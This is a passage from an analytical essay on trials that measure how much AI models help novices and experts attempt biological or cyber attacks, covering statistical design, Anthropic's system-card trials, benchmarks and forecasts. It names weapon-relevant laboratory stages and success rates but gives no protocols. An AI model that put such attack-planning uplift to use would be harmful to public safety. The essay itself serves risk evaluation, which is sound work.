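Hong and colleagues designed their study as a superiority trial, which tests whether AI improves results. A developer who wants to show that a model is safe needs to test instead whether any improvement is too small to matter. Before such a trial, statisticians choose a margin, which is the smallest effect that would be worrying. Afterwards, they check whether the whole confidence interval lies below it.

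The trial had no such margin, but the difference in completion rates was −1.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −9.9 to +6.9, so it would have passed a test with a margin of 10 points and failed one with a margin of 5. On the ratio scale, it would have ruled out a tripling of the completion rate but not a doubling. The choice of scale matters because a doubling from 6.6% is a gain of less than 7 points. A government worried about a few extra successes among thousands of attempts would want a much smaller margin than one worried only about a large share of novices succeeding.

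Ruling out a small gain takes many participants. If AI truly had no effect, a trial would need about 390 people per arm to have an 80% chance of ruling out a gain of 5 points. If AI truly added 2 points, the same test would need about 1,200 per arm, because the true effect would be closer to the 5-point margin. Testing against a margin therefore still requires a large trial when few people complete the task, but it keeps a small trial from looking reassuring. A superiority trial with too few people tends to produce a null result, which a developer can present as good news, whereas the same trial would fail a test against a margin because it couldn't rule out the gain.

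### Larger pilots and longer trials

Hong and colleagues suggest larger pilots, which would probably have exposed the error in their plan. If 50 novices had attempted the core tasks with only the internet, about nine would have finished at the rate implied by the plan, but only about three at the rate seen in the trial. But a pilot of that size would have needed about a third as many people as the trial itself. It would also have taken another eight weeks, because the researchers would have had to run the full eight-week sequence to find out how many people finished.

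They also suggest giving people more time. The study lasted 58 days, and the researchers estimate that half of the AI arm had succeeded at growing cells by day 31 and half of the control arm by day 45. The rest of the control arm had less than two weeks left to produce the virus, if they grew cells at all. More time would probably raise completion rates and make any difference in them easier to detect. But if AI mainly saves time, the control arm could catch up in a longer trial, and completion rates would no longer show a real effect on speed. People would also have more opportunity to drop out.

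Researchers could choose easier tasks instead, but AI has little room to help when most people succeed without it, as most of the control arm did at Los Alamos.

### A trial that could settle the question

A convincing test of whether AI at least doubles novices' completion rate would keep the full core sequence as its main outcome and recruit at least 320 people per arm. Since the baseline is so uncertain, it should recruit in waves. After the first wave, a statistician would look at only the combined completion rate of both arms and use it to set the final number of participants. The researchers would register a margin for ruling out a large effect and a single rule for combining the step-by-step results. They would run the trial for longer than eight weeks and record completion times, so that readers could distinguish an effect on speed from an effect on eventual success.

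A trial of this size would be demanding but not unrealistic. One of the uplift studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with practitioners had nearly 5,000 participants, although a laboratory trial needs far more space and supervision than an online one. Righetti suggests in his essay for METR that a trial could keep recruiting new participants as new models appear, so that numbers build up over time. Researchers could combine the waves of participants only if each wave had its own control arm and the models were similar enough for an average effect to be meaningful.

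The forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues expected 7% of the AI arm to finish if the 2025 trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. If the forecasters are right, a trial of the original size would most likely produce another null result in either year, because detecting even a rise from 6.6% to 11% would take about 650 people per arm.

Researchers could run smaller trials by recruiting people who are more likely to succeed. In Hong and colleagues' trial, the score on a nonverbal reasoning test was the only measured characteristic that clearly predicted success at growing cells. Each additional standard deviation was associated with about 1.9 times the odds of success. Only 127 people took the test, at the end of the trial, but a future team could give it before assignment and recruit high scorers. If 20% of high scorers finished without AI, about 80 people per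 arm would be enough to detect a doubling of that rate. The trial would then measure uplift for unusually able novices rather than novices in general, which is an improvement only if able novices are the people most likely to attempt an attack.

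## Do trial participants and tasks represent real attackers?

Researchers can't recruit terrorists, so they recruit volunteers as stand-ins and give them tasks that resemble part of an attack. Paskov and colleagues point out that the stand-ins' motives, incentives and constraints differ systematically from those of real adversaries. Even a sample of thousands wouldn't remove these differences, so it matters whether each one raises or lowers the estimate of uplift.

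### Choosing the stand-ins

The right participants for a trial depend on the attacker they represent. Undergraduates with no laboratory experience can represent an amateur acting alone, and biologists with PhDs can represent someone with scientific training but no knowledge of weapons. Red-teamers can represent a group planning an operation, as they did for RAND. Cost also affects the choice. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that a study of AI in legal work had used law students because lawyers' time was too expensive. Researchers may also favour reliable people, which reduces dropout but makes the sample less typical.

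People behind past biological attacks often had more training than the participants in novice trials. People with graduate degrees led Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme, and a senior researcher at the US Army's biodefence institute probably sent the anthrax letters of 2001. These cases are a biased sample, so they are limited evidence that novice trials study the wrong people. Before AI, untrained people had little chance of success, and those who gave up early left no record. If AI changes who can succeed, it may also change who attempts an attack.

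### Persistence, help and materials

Hong and colleagues paid their participants by the hour, so a participant earned the same whether or not an experiment worked. A determined attacker would presumably try harder and for longer. But persistence also helps people without AI, so trials don't necessarily understate uplift for this reason. For example, if each attempt at a task independently had a 2% chance of success without AI and a 4% chance with it, making more attempts would raise the overall chance of success in both cases.

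| Attempts | Success without AI | Success with AI | Risk difference | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 4% | 2 points | 2.0 |
| 20 | 33% | 56% | 23 points | 1.7 |
| 200 | 98% | 100% | 2 points | 1.0 |

A trial that allows one attempt would greatly understate how many percentage points AI adds to the chance of success for someone who tries 20 times. For someone who tries 200 times, AI makes almost no difference to eventual success, although it saves a lot of time. In both cases, the risk ratio from the one-attempt trial is too high.

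Restrictions on asking other people for help, like those in the trial by Hong and colleagues, probably make uplift look larger. A real attacker without AI could ask a scientist for advice under a false pretext, though this might arouse suspicion. The restrictions applied to both arms, but participants with a chatbot needed human advice less. A more realistic trial would let both arms use everything an attacker could, except that the control arm would have no AI.

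An attacker with money can hire someone with a skill they lack, and a group may already include such a person. AI adds less in either case, so a trial of people working alone may overstate uplift for a well-staffed group. Such a trial could instead understate uplift if AI's main benefit is helping specialists understand each other's work, which a person working alone doesn't need to do.

Trials also give participants a working laboratory. Olvera's *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* describes the problems an attacker would face without one. Equipment breaks or drifts out of adjustment, and calling a technician could expose the plot. Biological materials spoil, sometimes at rates that nobody has published.

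Suppose AI raises the success rate in a supplied laboratory from 10% to 20%, but only one attacker in 20 can set up an equivalent laboratory undetected. The overall success rate then rises from 0.5% to 1%, a gain of half a percentage point instead of ten, while the risk ratio is still 2. If AI also doubles the chance of setting up the laboratory, the overall rate rises from 0.5% to 2%, and the ratio is 4. A trial that supplies the laboratory therefore overstates the gain in percentage points but can understate the risk ratio.

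Olvera argues that an unskilled attacker using AI would still be extremely unlikely to succeed, since even seven steps with a 50% chance each give an overall chance below 1%. That calculation allows only one try at each step. With three independent tries at each, the overall chance is about 39%. The argument's strength therefore depends on how many times an attacker can retry a failed step, and short trials with free materials provide little evidence about that.

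### One route or many

Researchers usually have to choose one way of carrying out a task, because a study that allowed every possible way would be unmanageable. Real attackers can choose among them, so a trial's estimate can be too low or too high.

| | Success without AI | Success with AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | 10% | 10% | 0 points |
| Route B | 4% | 20% | 16 points |
| Attacker who picks the better route | 10% | 20% | 10 points |

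A trial of route A would miss the danger because it would find no uplift. A trial of route B would find an uplift of 16 points, which is too high for an attacker who would have used route A without AI.

If attackers always know their best route, testing every route would at least give an upper limit on their uplift, which is the largest uplift on any single route. An attacker's uplift is the best success rate with AI minus the best rate without it. This can't exceed the uplift on the route that is best with AI, because the attacker's best rate without AI is at least as high as the unaided rate on that route.

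The ceiling no longer applies if AI helps people choose a route. Suppose AI doesn't improve anyone's chances on either route, but it recommends route A, which has a 10% chance of success, to an attacker who would otherwise have picked route B, which has a 4% chance. The attacker's chance of success rises by 6 percentage points, even though separate trials of the two routes would show no benefit. A study in which participants choose their own route would capture this benefit, but it would need more participants because their results would vary more.

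### Anthropic's trials

Companies rarely publish trials of their own models. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven AI companies and listed a trial only for Anthropic. It evidently did not count OpenAI's 2024 study of GPT-4. Anthropic describes its trials in system cards, the safety reports it issues with new models.

Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 describes a trial in which participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Each group had 8 to 10 participants, whom Anthropic calls novices and recruited through two outside firms. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had a Claude model without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

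The control group scored 25% on average, people with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42% and people with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic reports the uplift from Opus 4 as a ratio of 2.53. Every participant made at least one critical failure, an error serious enough to make the plan fail. Anthropic gives a margin of ±13 points for both the control and Opus 4 scores, but its account of the trial doesn't explain what the margin represents. The difference between these two scores is very unlikely to be due to chance if the margin is the standard deviation between participants, but it is only borderline significant if the margin is the standard error of each average.

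Anthropic followed this with trials in which PhD-level biologists wrote a laboratory protocol for making a virus. The rubric includes 18 possible critical failures. The table draws on Anthropic's system cards for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) and Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026).

| Model | People with AI / control | Days allowed | Average score | Critical failures | Ratio to control score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
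| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | – | – | 0.403 | 9.57 | 1.32 |
| Claude Opus 4 | – | 2 | 0.498 | 8.36 | 1.82 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 / 11 | 4 | 0.668 | 5.8 | 1.97 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 / 6 | 3 | – | 6.6 | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 12 / 6 | 3 | See below | 4.3 | See below |

People who used Opus 4.6 made more critical failures than people who used the older Opus 4.5. They also had one day less, although Anthropic allowed everyone 16 hours of work. With groups this small, chance could also explain the gap. The number of failures listed for Opus 4.5 is 5.8 in the earlier card and 5.6 in the later one. Neither card includes an explanation for this small difference.

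Extra time helped people without AI as well. The reported scores and ratios imply that the control group averaged about 0.27 in the two-day Opus 4 trial and 0.34 in the four-day Opus 4.5 trial. If Anthropic had compared the Opus 4.5 group with the older control group, the ratio would have been 2.4 instead of 1.97, above the warning level of 2 that Anthropic had registered in advance. Anthropic was right to use the control group that had the same amount of time, because a change in working conditions could easily pass for an effect of the model.

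Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview reports that people with the model wrote significantly better protocols than the control group. The card's text does not state the average scores, and published readings of them conflict. One gives 0.64 with the model and 0.37 without it, while *Section 2*, an online summary of the card, gives 0.27 for the control group. If the 0.64 is right, people with the model could have scored either 1.7 or 2.4 times as high as the control group, so neither ratio is a safe basis for comparing Mythos Preview with earlier models.

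The count of critical failures is clearer. Participants using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3, which is low enough that it would have crossed the warning level of 4.5 that Anthropic had registered for the Opus 4.5 trial, but the new card sets the level at 1.8. Nobody in any group produced a complete protocol, and the best had two critical failures. If success means a protocol that could work, the trial found no successes, and the only clear improvement was in how close people came.

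In another trial in the same card, ten PhD-level biologists were asked to use Mythos Preview to construct a scenario for a catastrophic attack. Outside experts judged no plan both highly uplifted and likely to succeed. Anthropic calls this an uplift trial but describes no control arm, so the trial can't show how much the model helped.

The accounts of the virology trials omit how Anthropic assigned people to groups, so it is hard to know whether the trials were randomised. Anthropic also withholds some thresholds and results on weapons risks as too sensitive to publish, although it shares the full assessment with its outside testing partners. Secrecy is reasonable for a method of making a virus, but it means readers have to trust that the rubric gives credit for the right things.

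Written plans may be poor evidence of what people would do in a laboratory. Anthropic calls text-based trials "substantially weaker proxies" for real scenarios. Its *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a small laboratory trial the company ran in 2024 with eight people and basic tasks. The trial showed no sign of uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet. Anthropic took this as a hint that hands-on skill may be less of a barrier than many experts believe. Hong and colleagues later gave novices harder tasks, which few could finish, so this may be true only of simple tasks.

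The system cards for later models rely more on expert judgement. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers, but judged that it fell short of the threshold for help with novel weapons. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the next version, agrees that Mythos 5.1 probably falls short of the same threshold. But it objects that the decision relied on few experts, perhaps fewer than ten in some evaluations, and that Anthropic disclosed no independent check on chemical and biological risks.

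### Experts first, novices in greater numbers

Some critics argue that novices' success in a trial is a late warning sign. A trained person knows what to ask a model and can recognise a wrong answer, so trained people should benefit from a new capability before novices do. If a developer waits for novices to succeed in a trial, people with partial training may already have been dangerous for some time.

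Novices, however, far outnumber experts. Suppose one person in a million would commit mass murder if they had the means. A country of 300 million would have 300 such people, but on average only 0.2 of them would be among its 200,000 biology PhDs. For experts to carry out as many successful attacks as novices, each willing expert would have to be 1,500 times as likely to succeed as a willing novice.

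A gap that large is plausible while a novice's chance of success is close to zero, but not once novices begin to succeed regularly. Both sides can therefore be right, because experts would probably become dangerous first and novices could account for more attacks later. The calculation also assumes that experts are as likely as anyone else to want to attack, which nobody has established.

Among trained people, the most skilled may not gain the most from AI. A specialist who can already complete a task has little room to improve, while someone who lacks one or two skills could go from almost certain failure to a reasonable chance of success. When Anthropic asked more than a dozen specialists to probe Mythos Preview, several independently concluded that it helped most where the user knew least. One cautioned that people may also be worse at noticing errors outside their own field. The specialists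 could consistently construct largely feasible scenarios with the model, but Anthropic notes that experts can already find such routes, so this is weak evidence of uplift.

Trials with experts are difficult because experts are scarce and differ widely in skill. A crossover design would help. Each expert would complete two tasks of similar difficulty, one with AI and one without, in random order. If σ² is the variance of scores within each arm, ρ is the correlation between one person's scores on the two tasks, and N is the total number of people, the variance of the estimated uplift is:

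- two separate arms: 4σ² ÷ N
- crossover: 2σ²(1 − ρ) ÷ N

If people's scores with and without AI have a correlation of 0.6, a crossover trial needs a fifth as many participants as a trial with separate groups, although each person does two tasks. The design assumes that doing the first task doesn't make the second easier. This is more reasonable for experts, who already know the standard methods, than for novices. But an expert who uses AI first may still pick up ideas that help on the task they do without AI, which would make uplift look smaller.

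### Trials of cyber attack

Cyber attacks are easier to imitate than biological attacks. The main equipment is a computer, and companies already pay security professionals to break into their systems, so researchers can recruit people who have an attacker's skills. They can also record whether a participant gained access to a test network, instead of asking experts to grade a written plan.

A practitioner working on a cybersecurity trial told Paskov and colleagues that the team's big challenge was whether its laboratory environments resembled real ones. If they don't, the practitioner said, "then who cares about the uplift that's given?" The interview study reports no results from that trial, so it gives no uplift estimate to compare with those from biology.

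Whether an unrealistic trial overstates or understates uplift would depend on its design. A test network with no defenders makes attacks easier in both arms, and the trial cannot measure any help that AI gives in avoiding detection. If the designers planted a weakness that a model can recognise from published exercises, the trial would overstate uplift against real systems. A stronger trial would have professionals attack a copy of a working network while a defence team tries to stop them.

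### The choice of comparison

Paskov and colleagues found that some studies limit the control arm to basic internet searches, while others provide alternative software or human experts. The choice of control can change the estimated uplift as much as the choice of participants can.

In the attack-planning trial that Anthropic ran in 2025, Opus 4 raised the average score by 38 points compared with the internet alone, but by only 21 points compared with Sonnet 4. The ratios are 2.5 and 1.5. Now suppose that a freely downloadable model had enabled people to score 55%. Compared with that model, Opus 4 would have added just 8 points. All three figures could be correct, because they answer different questions:

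| Comparison | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Internet without AI | How much has AI as a whole added to what people can do? |
| Developer's previous model | How much would this release add to the developer's own products? |
| Best freely downloadable model | How much could the developer prevent by withholding this model? |

Anthropic defends using the internet as the control condition because it is the most easily accessible alternative to AI. That was a natural choice in 2023, but chatbots and search engines with AI summaries are now easily accessible too. An internet-only control arm therefore no longer represents what an attacker would do if one company withheld one model. It represents what an attacker could use at a fixed point in the past, and Anthropic explicitly measures uplift against the tools available in 2023.

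A fixed reference point makes gradual change visible. If each new model improves results by a factor of 1.2 over its predecessor, no single release looks alarming, but five releases multiply the original result by about 2.5. One practitioner called this a "boiling frog" problem. If a model is instead compared with the best downloadable one, every developer could say that its release adds little to what others already provide. Yet a government that ignored downloadable models would overestimate what it could achieve by restricting a single company.

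Reporting uplift as a ratio makes the result even more sensitive to the control arm. Anthropic had decided that a ratio of 5 in its attack-planning trial would indicate significant additional risk. But when the control group averages 25%, a perfect score gives a ratio of only 4. (Its alternative threshold, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, was also out of reach if it meant a gain of 80 percentage points.) A trial with three arms (the internet alone, the best downloadable model and the new model) would avoid having to choose one comparison, but would need 50% more participants than a two-arm trial with arms of the same size.

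### Measuring the bias

Researchers can test how some of these mismatches affect uplift by varying the conditions within a trial. For example, they could randomly offer half the participants in each arm a large bonus for finishing. If the bonus increases uplift, trials that pay by the hour probably underestimate how much AI helps motivated people, and if it reduces uplift, they probably overestimate it. Researchers could also vary the time limit, the team size or whether participants can choose their own route.

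Testing whether a bonus changes uplift requires many participants. A trial that splits people equally among the four combinations of AI access and bonus needs about four times as many people to detect a 10-point change in uplift from the bonus as to detect a 10-point uplift. That is impractical for a laboratory study where success is rare, but feasible for a shorter online task with scores. Giving the same task to novices, graduates and specialists would show whether uplift rises or falls with skill, but would also require large groups.

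Researchers need records of real misuse to study people who intend to kill, because experiments on volunteers cannot vary that intention. Anthropic monitors its services for harmful activity, and researchers could use malicious users' questions to check whether those users need help with the steps that trials test. Such records would miss people who avoid detection or use downloadable models. Cybercrime may offer a better check because it is common. If a trial found that AI greatly helps unskilled people with one type of intrusion but not another, investigators could look for a corresponding shift in the attacks that unskilled criminals carry out.

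## Do benchmarks and forecasts predict what trials find?

Researchers need far longer to set up a laboratory trial than to run a benchmark. Righetti says in his essay for METR that the trial with 153 novices took four people more than a year of dedicated work, whereas a developer can put a set of questions to a new model in an afternoon. If benchmark scores or expert forecasts reliably predicted trial results, developers could use them for most decisions and run trials only as an occasional check.

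### What makes a good surrogate

A surrogate measure is a quick or cheap substitute for measuring the outcome that matters. Medicine relies on many surrogates, and some have been badly misleading. In the 1980s doctors gave drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats to people who had survived a heart attack, because survivors with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die. The drugs did suppress the irregular beats, but when the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared two of them with a placebo, patients who took the drugs died at more than twice the rate of those who took the placebo.

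A surrogate can correlate closely with an outcome and still mislead researchers about a treatment's effect on that outcome. To trust the surrogate, they need to know that a treatment's effect on it predicts the treatment's effect on the outcome.

Suppose novices who score 40% on a written test succeed in the laboratory 10% of the time, and novices who score 80% succeed 30% of the time. If a chatbot raises everyone's test score from 40% to 80%, laboratory success might stay close to 10%, well below the 30% an analyst might expect, because people who copied the chatbot's answers would know no more than before. They could still consult it in the laboratory, but only about problems they had noticed and could describe.

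A benchmark that tests a model alone is even further from the real outcome, because it involves no people. To predict uplift from such a score, an analyst must assume that a model's knowledge improves people's answers and that better answers lead to better laboratory work. Researchers have tested both assumptions with models from mid-2025.

### Large gains on written tasks

The Virology Capabilities Test, developed by SecureBio, has 322 questions about what has gone wrong in an experiment and how to fix it. About three dozen experts who answered parts of it averaged 22%, according to Hindustan Times, while the latest models scored between 55% and 61%. One leading 2025 model outscored 94% of expert virologists, even on questions from their own specialities.

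*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested whether novices could use such knowledge. Participants did computer-based tasks from this test and seven other benchmarks. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks with only the internet. Another 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, typically did one longer coding task each, either with or without AI.

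Accuracy was about 5% among novices without AI and just over 17% among those with it, or roughly three and a half times as high. The headline result that novices with AI were "4.16 times as accurate" (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) is an odds ratio, not a ratio of accuracy rates. Accuracy was low partly because many questions gave credit only to people who picked out every correct statement in a list.

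| Benchmark | Novices, internet only | Novices with AI | Experts, internet only | Models alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% | – |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% | 41.1% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | – | 25.3% | 32.5% | 49.2% |

Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four benchmarks for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores. The comparison may overstate the novices' advantage, since experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while novices generally had ample time, and up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

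On many benchmarks, the models scored higher alone than novices did using them. The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult questions from many subjects, on which novices with AI scored 27.8% and the best model alone 21.1%. However, a few participants had found some of these questions posted in full online. Zhang and colleagues stopped collecting data on that benchmark early to limit the problem, but the result is still only weak evidence that people add to what the models know.

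AI made no clear difference on a long virology design task, where people without it averaged 58.2% and people with it averaged 53.4%. Zhang and colleagues suggest this was because they had given everyone the scientific paper the task was based on. If so, much of the uplift elsewhere may have come from finding the right source, and would be smaller for anyone who already had it. Model refusals and a missing section of the instructions also affected this task.

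The study is good evidence that AI can greatly improve answers to written questions, but the size of the effect is less certain. All the results on written questions come from ten people, whom the researchers alternated between conditions instead of assigning at random. Some participants had experience testing language models or writing prompts, which most novices lack.

### The same models in the laboratory

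Hong and colleagues ran their laboratory trial at about the same time and used many of the same models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. They chose the models because they did well on biology benchmarks such as the Virology Capabilities Test. Expressing the laboratory results as odds ratios puts them on the same scale as the 4.16. The intervals for the laboratory tasks are approximations calculated from the number of people who succeeded.

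| Task | Success without AI | Success with AI | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-based tasks (Zhang and colleagues) | about 5% | over 17% | 4.2 (2.6–6.9) |
| Growing cells | 55% | 69% | 1.8 (0.9–3.5) |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% | 0.8 (0.4–1.9) |
| Producing the virus | 12% | 18% | 1.7 (0.7–4.1) |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 1.6 (0.5–5.3) |
| All three core tasks | 7% | 5% | 0.8 (0.2–3.0) |

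Most of the laboratory intervals overlap with the interval from the computer-based tasks, so the two studies conflict less than "fourfold uplift" and "no significant uplift" suggest. The interval for assembling DNA, however, lies entirely below 2.6, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap on that task.

The two studies show that an analyst who assumed the effect on written tasks would be the same in the laboratory would have been badly wrong about at least one important task. One pair of studies is not enough to establish how well a surrogate works in general.

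### What forecasters expected

Expert forecasts are even cheaper than benchmarks. Parry and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict the trial's results before they were known: 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The table gives the median forecasts for completing all three core tasks, and the ratio between them.

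| | Internet only | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Observed in the trial | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

Superforecasters' predictions were closest to the observed completion rates and virologists' were furthest away, although Parry and colleagues caution that the groups were small. The order changes for the effect of AI alone. The virologists' forecasts imply a ratio of 1.3 between novices' completion rates with and without AI, which is the closest to the observed 0.8 and almost the same as the later pooled estimate of 1.32. The virologists greatly overestimated how often novices would succeed, but they did not necessarily overestimate how much AI would multiply that success.

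The trial could not rule out any of these ratios, since its interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62. In percentage points, however, the forecasts imply gains of 15 for the whole group, 8 for superforecasters and 10 for virologists, all above the trial's upper limit of about 7.

Forecasters seem to make the opposite mistake about benchmarks. Parry and colleagues note that models have improved on them faster than most forecasters expected. Knowing that models score well may have led forecasters to expect too much from novices who use the models. If so, a forecast that agrees with a benchmark is not independent evidence, because the forecaster has already taken the benchmark into account.

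Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters what the trial would imply about the risk of a large human-caused disease outbreak, accidental or deliberate. The median forecast for such an outbreak in 2028 was 0.3%. When forecasters imagined a repeat of the trial in which 25% of people succeeded with AI and 5% without it, their median rose to 0.7%. The forecasters therefore treated the laboratory trial as a surrogate too, and expected a fivefold uplift in the laboratory to only slightly more than double the risk outside it.

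### A similar gap in medical advice

People can also fail to benefit from a capable model on tasks that involve no laboratory work. Bean and colleagues, in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical situations and asked what condition might be responsible and what kind of care to seek. They randomly assigned each person to use one of three language models or to a control group, who could use whatever they normally would at home.

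On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right kind of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right care in less than 44.2%, no better than the control arm. Bean and colleagues also tried another substitute for a trial, replacing the human participants with simulated patients, and found that the simulations did not predict how real people would fail.

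This trial had well over a thousand participants, so it is hard to dismiss as too small. Hands-on skill cannot explain its result either, because the tasks required none. Participants often left out details that the model needed, and sometimes did not adopt a correct suggestion.

Novices did gain in the study by Zhang and colleagues, perhaps because a benchmark question already contains most of the details a model needs and participants could pass it on as written. Someone describing symptoms or a failed experiment first has to work out which details matter. The novices in that study also had much more time and could compare several models.

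### Hands-on skill, poor elicitation or wrong advice

One explanation for the laboratory result is that written advice cannot teach manual technique. Biologists call such know-how tacit knowledge because people learn it through practice and find it hard to put into words. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* distinguishes "knowledge-based uplift" from "real uplift", which requires practical ability at the bench. Participants in both arms of the larger trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. This fits the explanation, since a video can show a technique that is hard to describe.

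But the evidence that AI helped was strongest for growing cells, which requires sterile technique and the ability to judge whether cells are healthy. The AI arm did slightly worse than the control arm at assembling DNA, which begins with a problem that participants could solve entirely at a computer. If hands-on skill were the main obstacle, AI should have helped least with the tasks that demanded the most of it.

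Another explanation is poor elicitation, meaning that participants did not get the best performance the models were capable of. Participants in the AI arm did use the models, sending an average of 23 prompts a day. However, Hong and colleagues point out that experts write benchmark questions in technical language, while novices may not know what to ask or when an answer is incomplete.

Zhang and colleagues found another sign of poor elicitation. Participants who deferred more to the models tended to do better, yet 83% tried to verify the models' answers, and some presumably rejected correct ones. More trust would not have helped everywhere, because a novice in the laboratory who trusted a wrong answer could lose days of work.

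In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues from SecureBio and RAND examined this third possibility, wrong advice. They used the trial's records to reconstruct what participants in the AI arm had done, and read their conversations with the models. They focused on the first part of the DNA task, in which participants had to choose the right pieces from a bank of 17 and a suitable way to join them. These choices require no manual skill, and the researchers expected models to get them right if given enough context.

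This step seemed to have gone well in the original data. The trial's researchers had recorded that 56 of the 60 people in the AI arm who requested materials requested the correct ones. Only 12 went on to finish the task, so poor technique at the bench looked like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested other pieces as well as the correct ones, so Rodriguez and colleagues checked participants' notebooks to see what each person had used in their last attempt.

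| Stage reached in the AI arm | Number of people |
|---|---|
| Assigned to the AI arm | 77 |
| Requested materials | 60 |
| Used the right pieces in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used a suitable method | 29 |
| Completed the task | 12 |

Only 29 people could have succeeded with the pieces and method they used, and 12 of them (41%) did. Based on the original data, the success rate would have been 12 out of 56, or 21%.

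By a rough calculation from these numbers, choosing the wrong pieces or method and failing at the bench were obstacles of similar size. If all 60 people had used the right pieces and method and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 of the 77 would have completed the task, or 32% instead of 16%. If the advice had been no better but everyone who chose correctly had succeeded at the bench, 29 would have completed it, or 38%.

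The 32% is probably too high. People who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench, so those who chose wrongly might have succeeded less than 41% of the time. Rodriguez and colleagues say only that the success rate at the bench "could be as high as" that.

Figures for the AI arm alone also don't show how much the bad advice reduced uplift. The 76 people in the control arm, who searched the web, had to make the same choices, and 14 of them completed the task. A similar count from their notebooks would show whether people with AI made worse choices than they did, or equally bad choices with more confidence.

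Poor elicitation and wrong advice are also hard to separate, because a vague question often produces a wrong answer. Rodriguez and colleagues found that mid-2025 models were much less reliable than 2026 models when prompts were poor. The same exchange could count as a user's failure to elicit the answer or as a model's failure to ask for missing information. A trial could separate the two by giving randomly chosen participants better training in using the models, or an expert who rewrites their questions.

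### Benchmarks closer to laboratory work

A benchmark might predict trial results better if it tested the decisions on which novices fail. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) describes a benchmark that the company Gamow Labs built from 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics. The model gets the records the laboratory had at the time and must choose the next step. Graders compare its choice with the laboratory's, using 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria for each task.

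The two best models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the criteria. The models interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next experiment, even though one-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge. An expert user could supply such a hint but a novice usually could not, which suggests that a model with expert knowledge can still be a poor guide for a novice.

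These are a company's own results, from a single run of each task. A laboratory's actual decision also isn't always the only good one. Nobody has yet shown that scores on this benchmark predict uplift. A more direct surrogate would be to give a new model the questions that novices asked in 2025, including the vague ones, and grade its answers. This would measure the quality of its advice under realistic conditions, but not whether people would follow it.

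### Whether the gap will shrink

There are good reasons to expect better laboratory results from newer models. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the serious mistakes they found, and they expect that future trials could find more uplift. Users may also become better at asking questions. Forecasters expected only 7% of people with AI to complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, but they answered before this analysis appeared.

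Better advice would only bring more people to the point where manual errors stop them. More than half of those who chose correctly still failed to complete the DNA task. Models that can watch a participant work might help with those errors, but the volunteers at Los Alamos who tried an early version found it distracting and unreliable.

The relationship between benchmark scores and trial results could also change if the scores stop rising. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a model released in November 2026 as highly capable in biology, with mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct step forward. If models become easier for novices to use while their scores stay level, a benchmark that once overstated uplift could fail to detect further increases.

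Researchers can find out whether AI's effect on written questions predicts its effect on laboratory tasks only by measuring both repeatedly. In each round, they would randomly assign people to work with or without AI and measure both effects. Two rounds are not enough, because a straight line fits any two points. With more rounds, covering weak and strong models, researchers could see how closely the two effects move together and how large a written gain has to be before a laboratory gain becomes likely.

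Trials of the original size would be too imprecise to test whether benchmarks predict changes in uplift if the outcome were completion of all three core tasks. So few participants complete all three that the odds ratios from two such trials would have to differ by a factor of nearly seven for the difference to be statistically significant. For growing cells, where far more participants succeed, a factor of about 2.5 would be enough. Researchers could therefore start by testing whether benchmarks predict progress on individual tasks, and use larger trials for the full sequence.

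Until they have such data, benchmarks are more useful for ruling uplift out than for estimating its size. A model that cannot answer questions about a task is unlikely to help a novice do it, so a low score could make a trial unnecessary. The leading models now score far too high to be ruled out on these grounds, so developers have no cheap way to tell how much of a model's knowledge a novice can use.

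## Can trials keep up with changing models?

Benchmarks cannot yet predict what trials find, so developers still have to run trials to learn how much a model helps people. But a trial takes months, and in that time the provider may alter the model, people in the control arm may start using AI, and newer models may come out. Some of these changes bias the trial's result, while others leave it correct but change the question it answers.

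### Models that change during a trial

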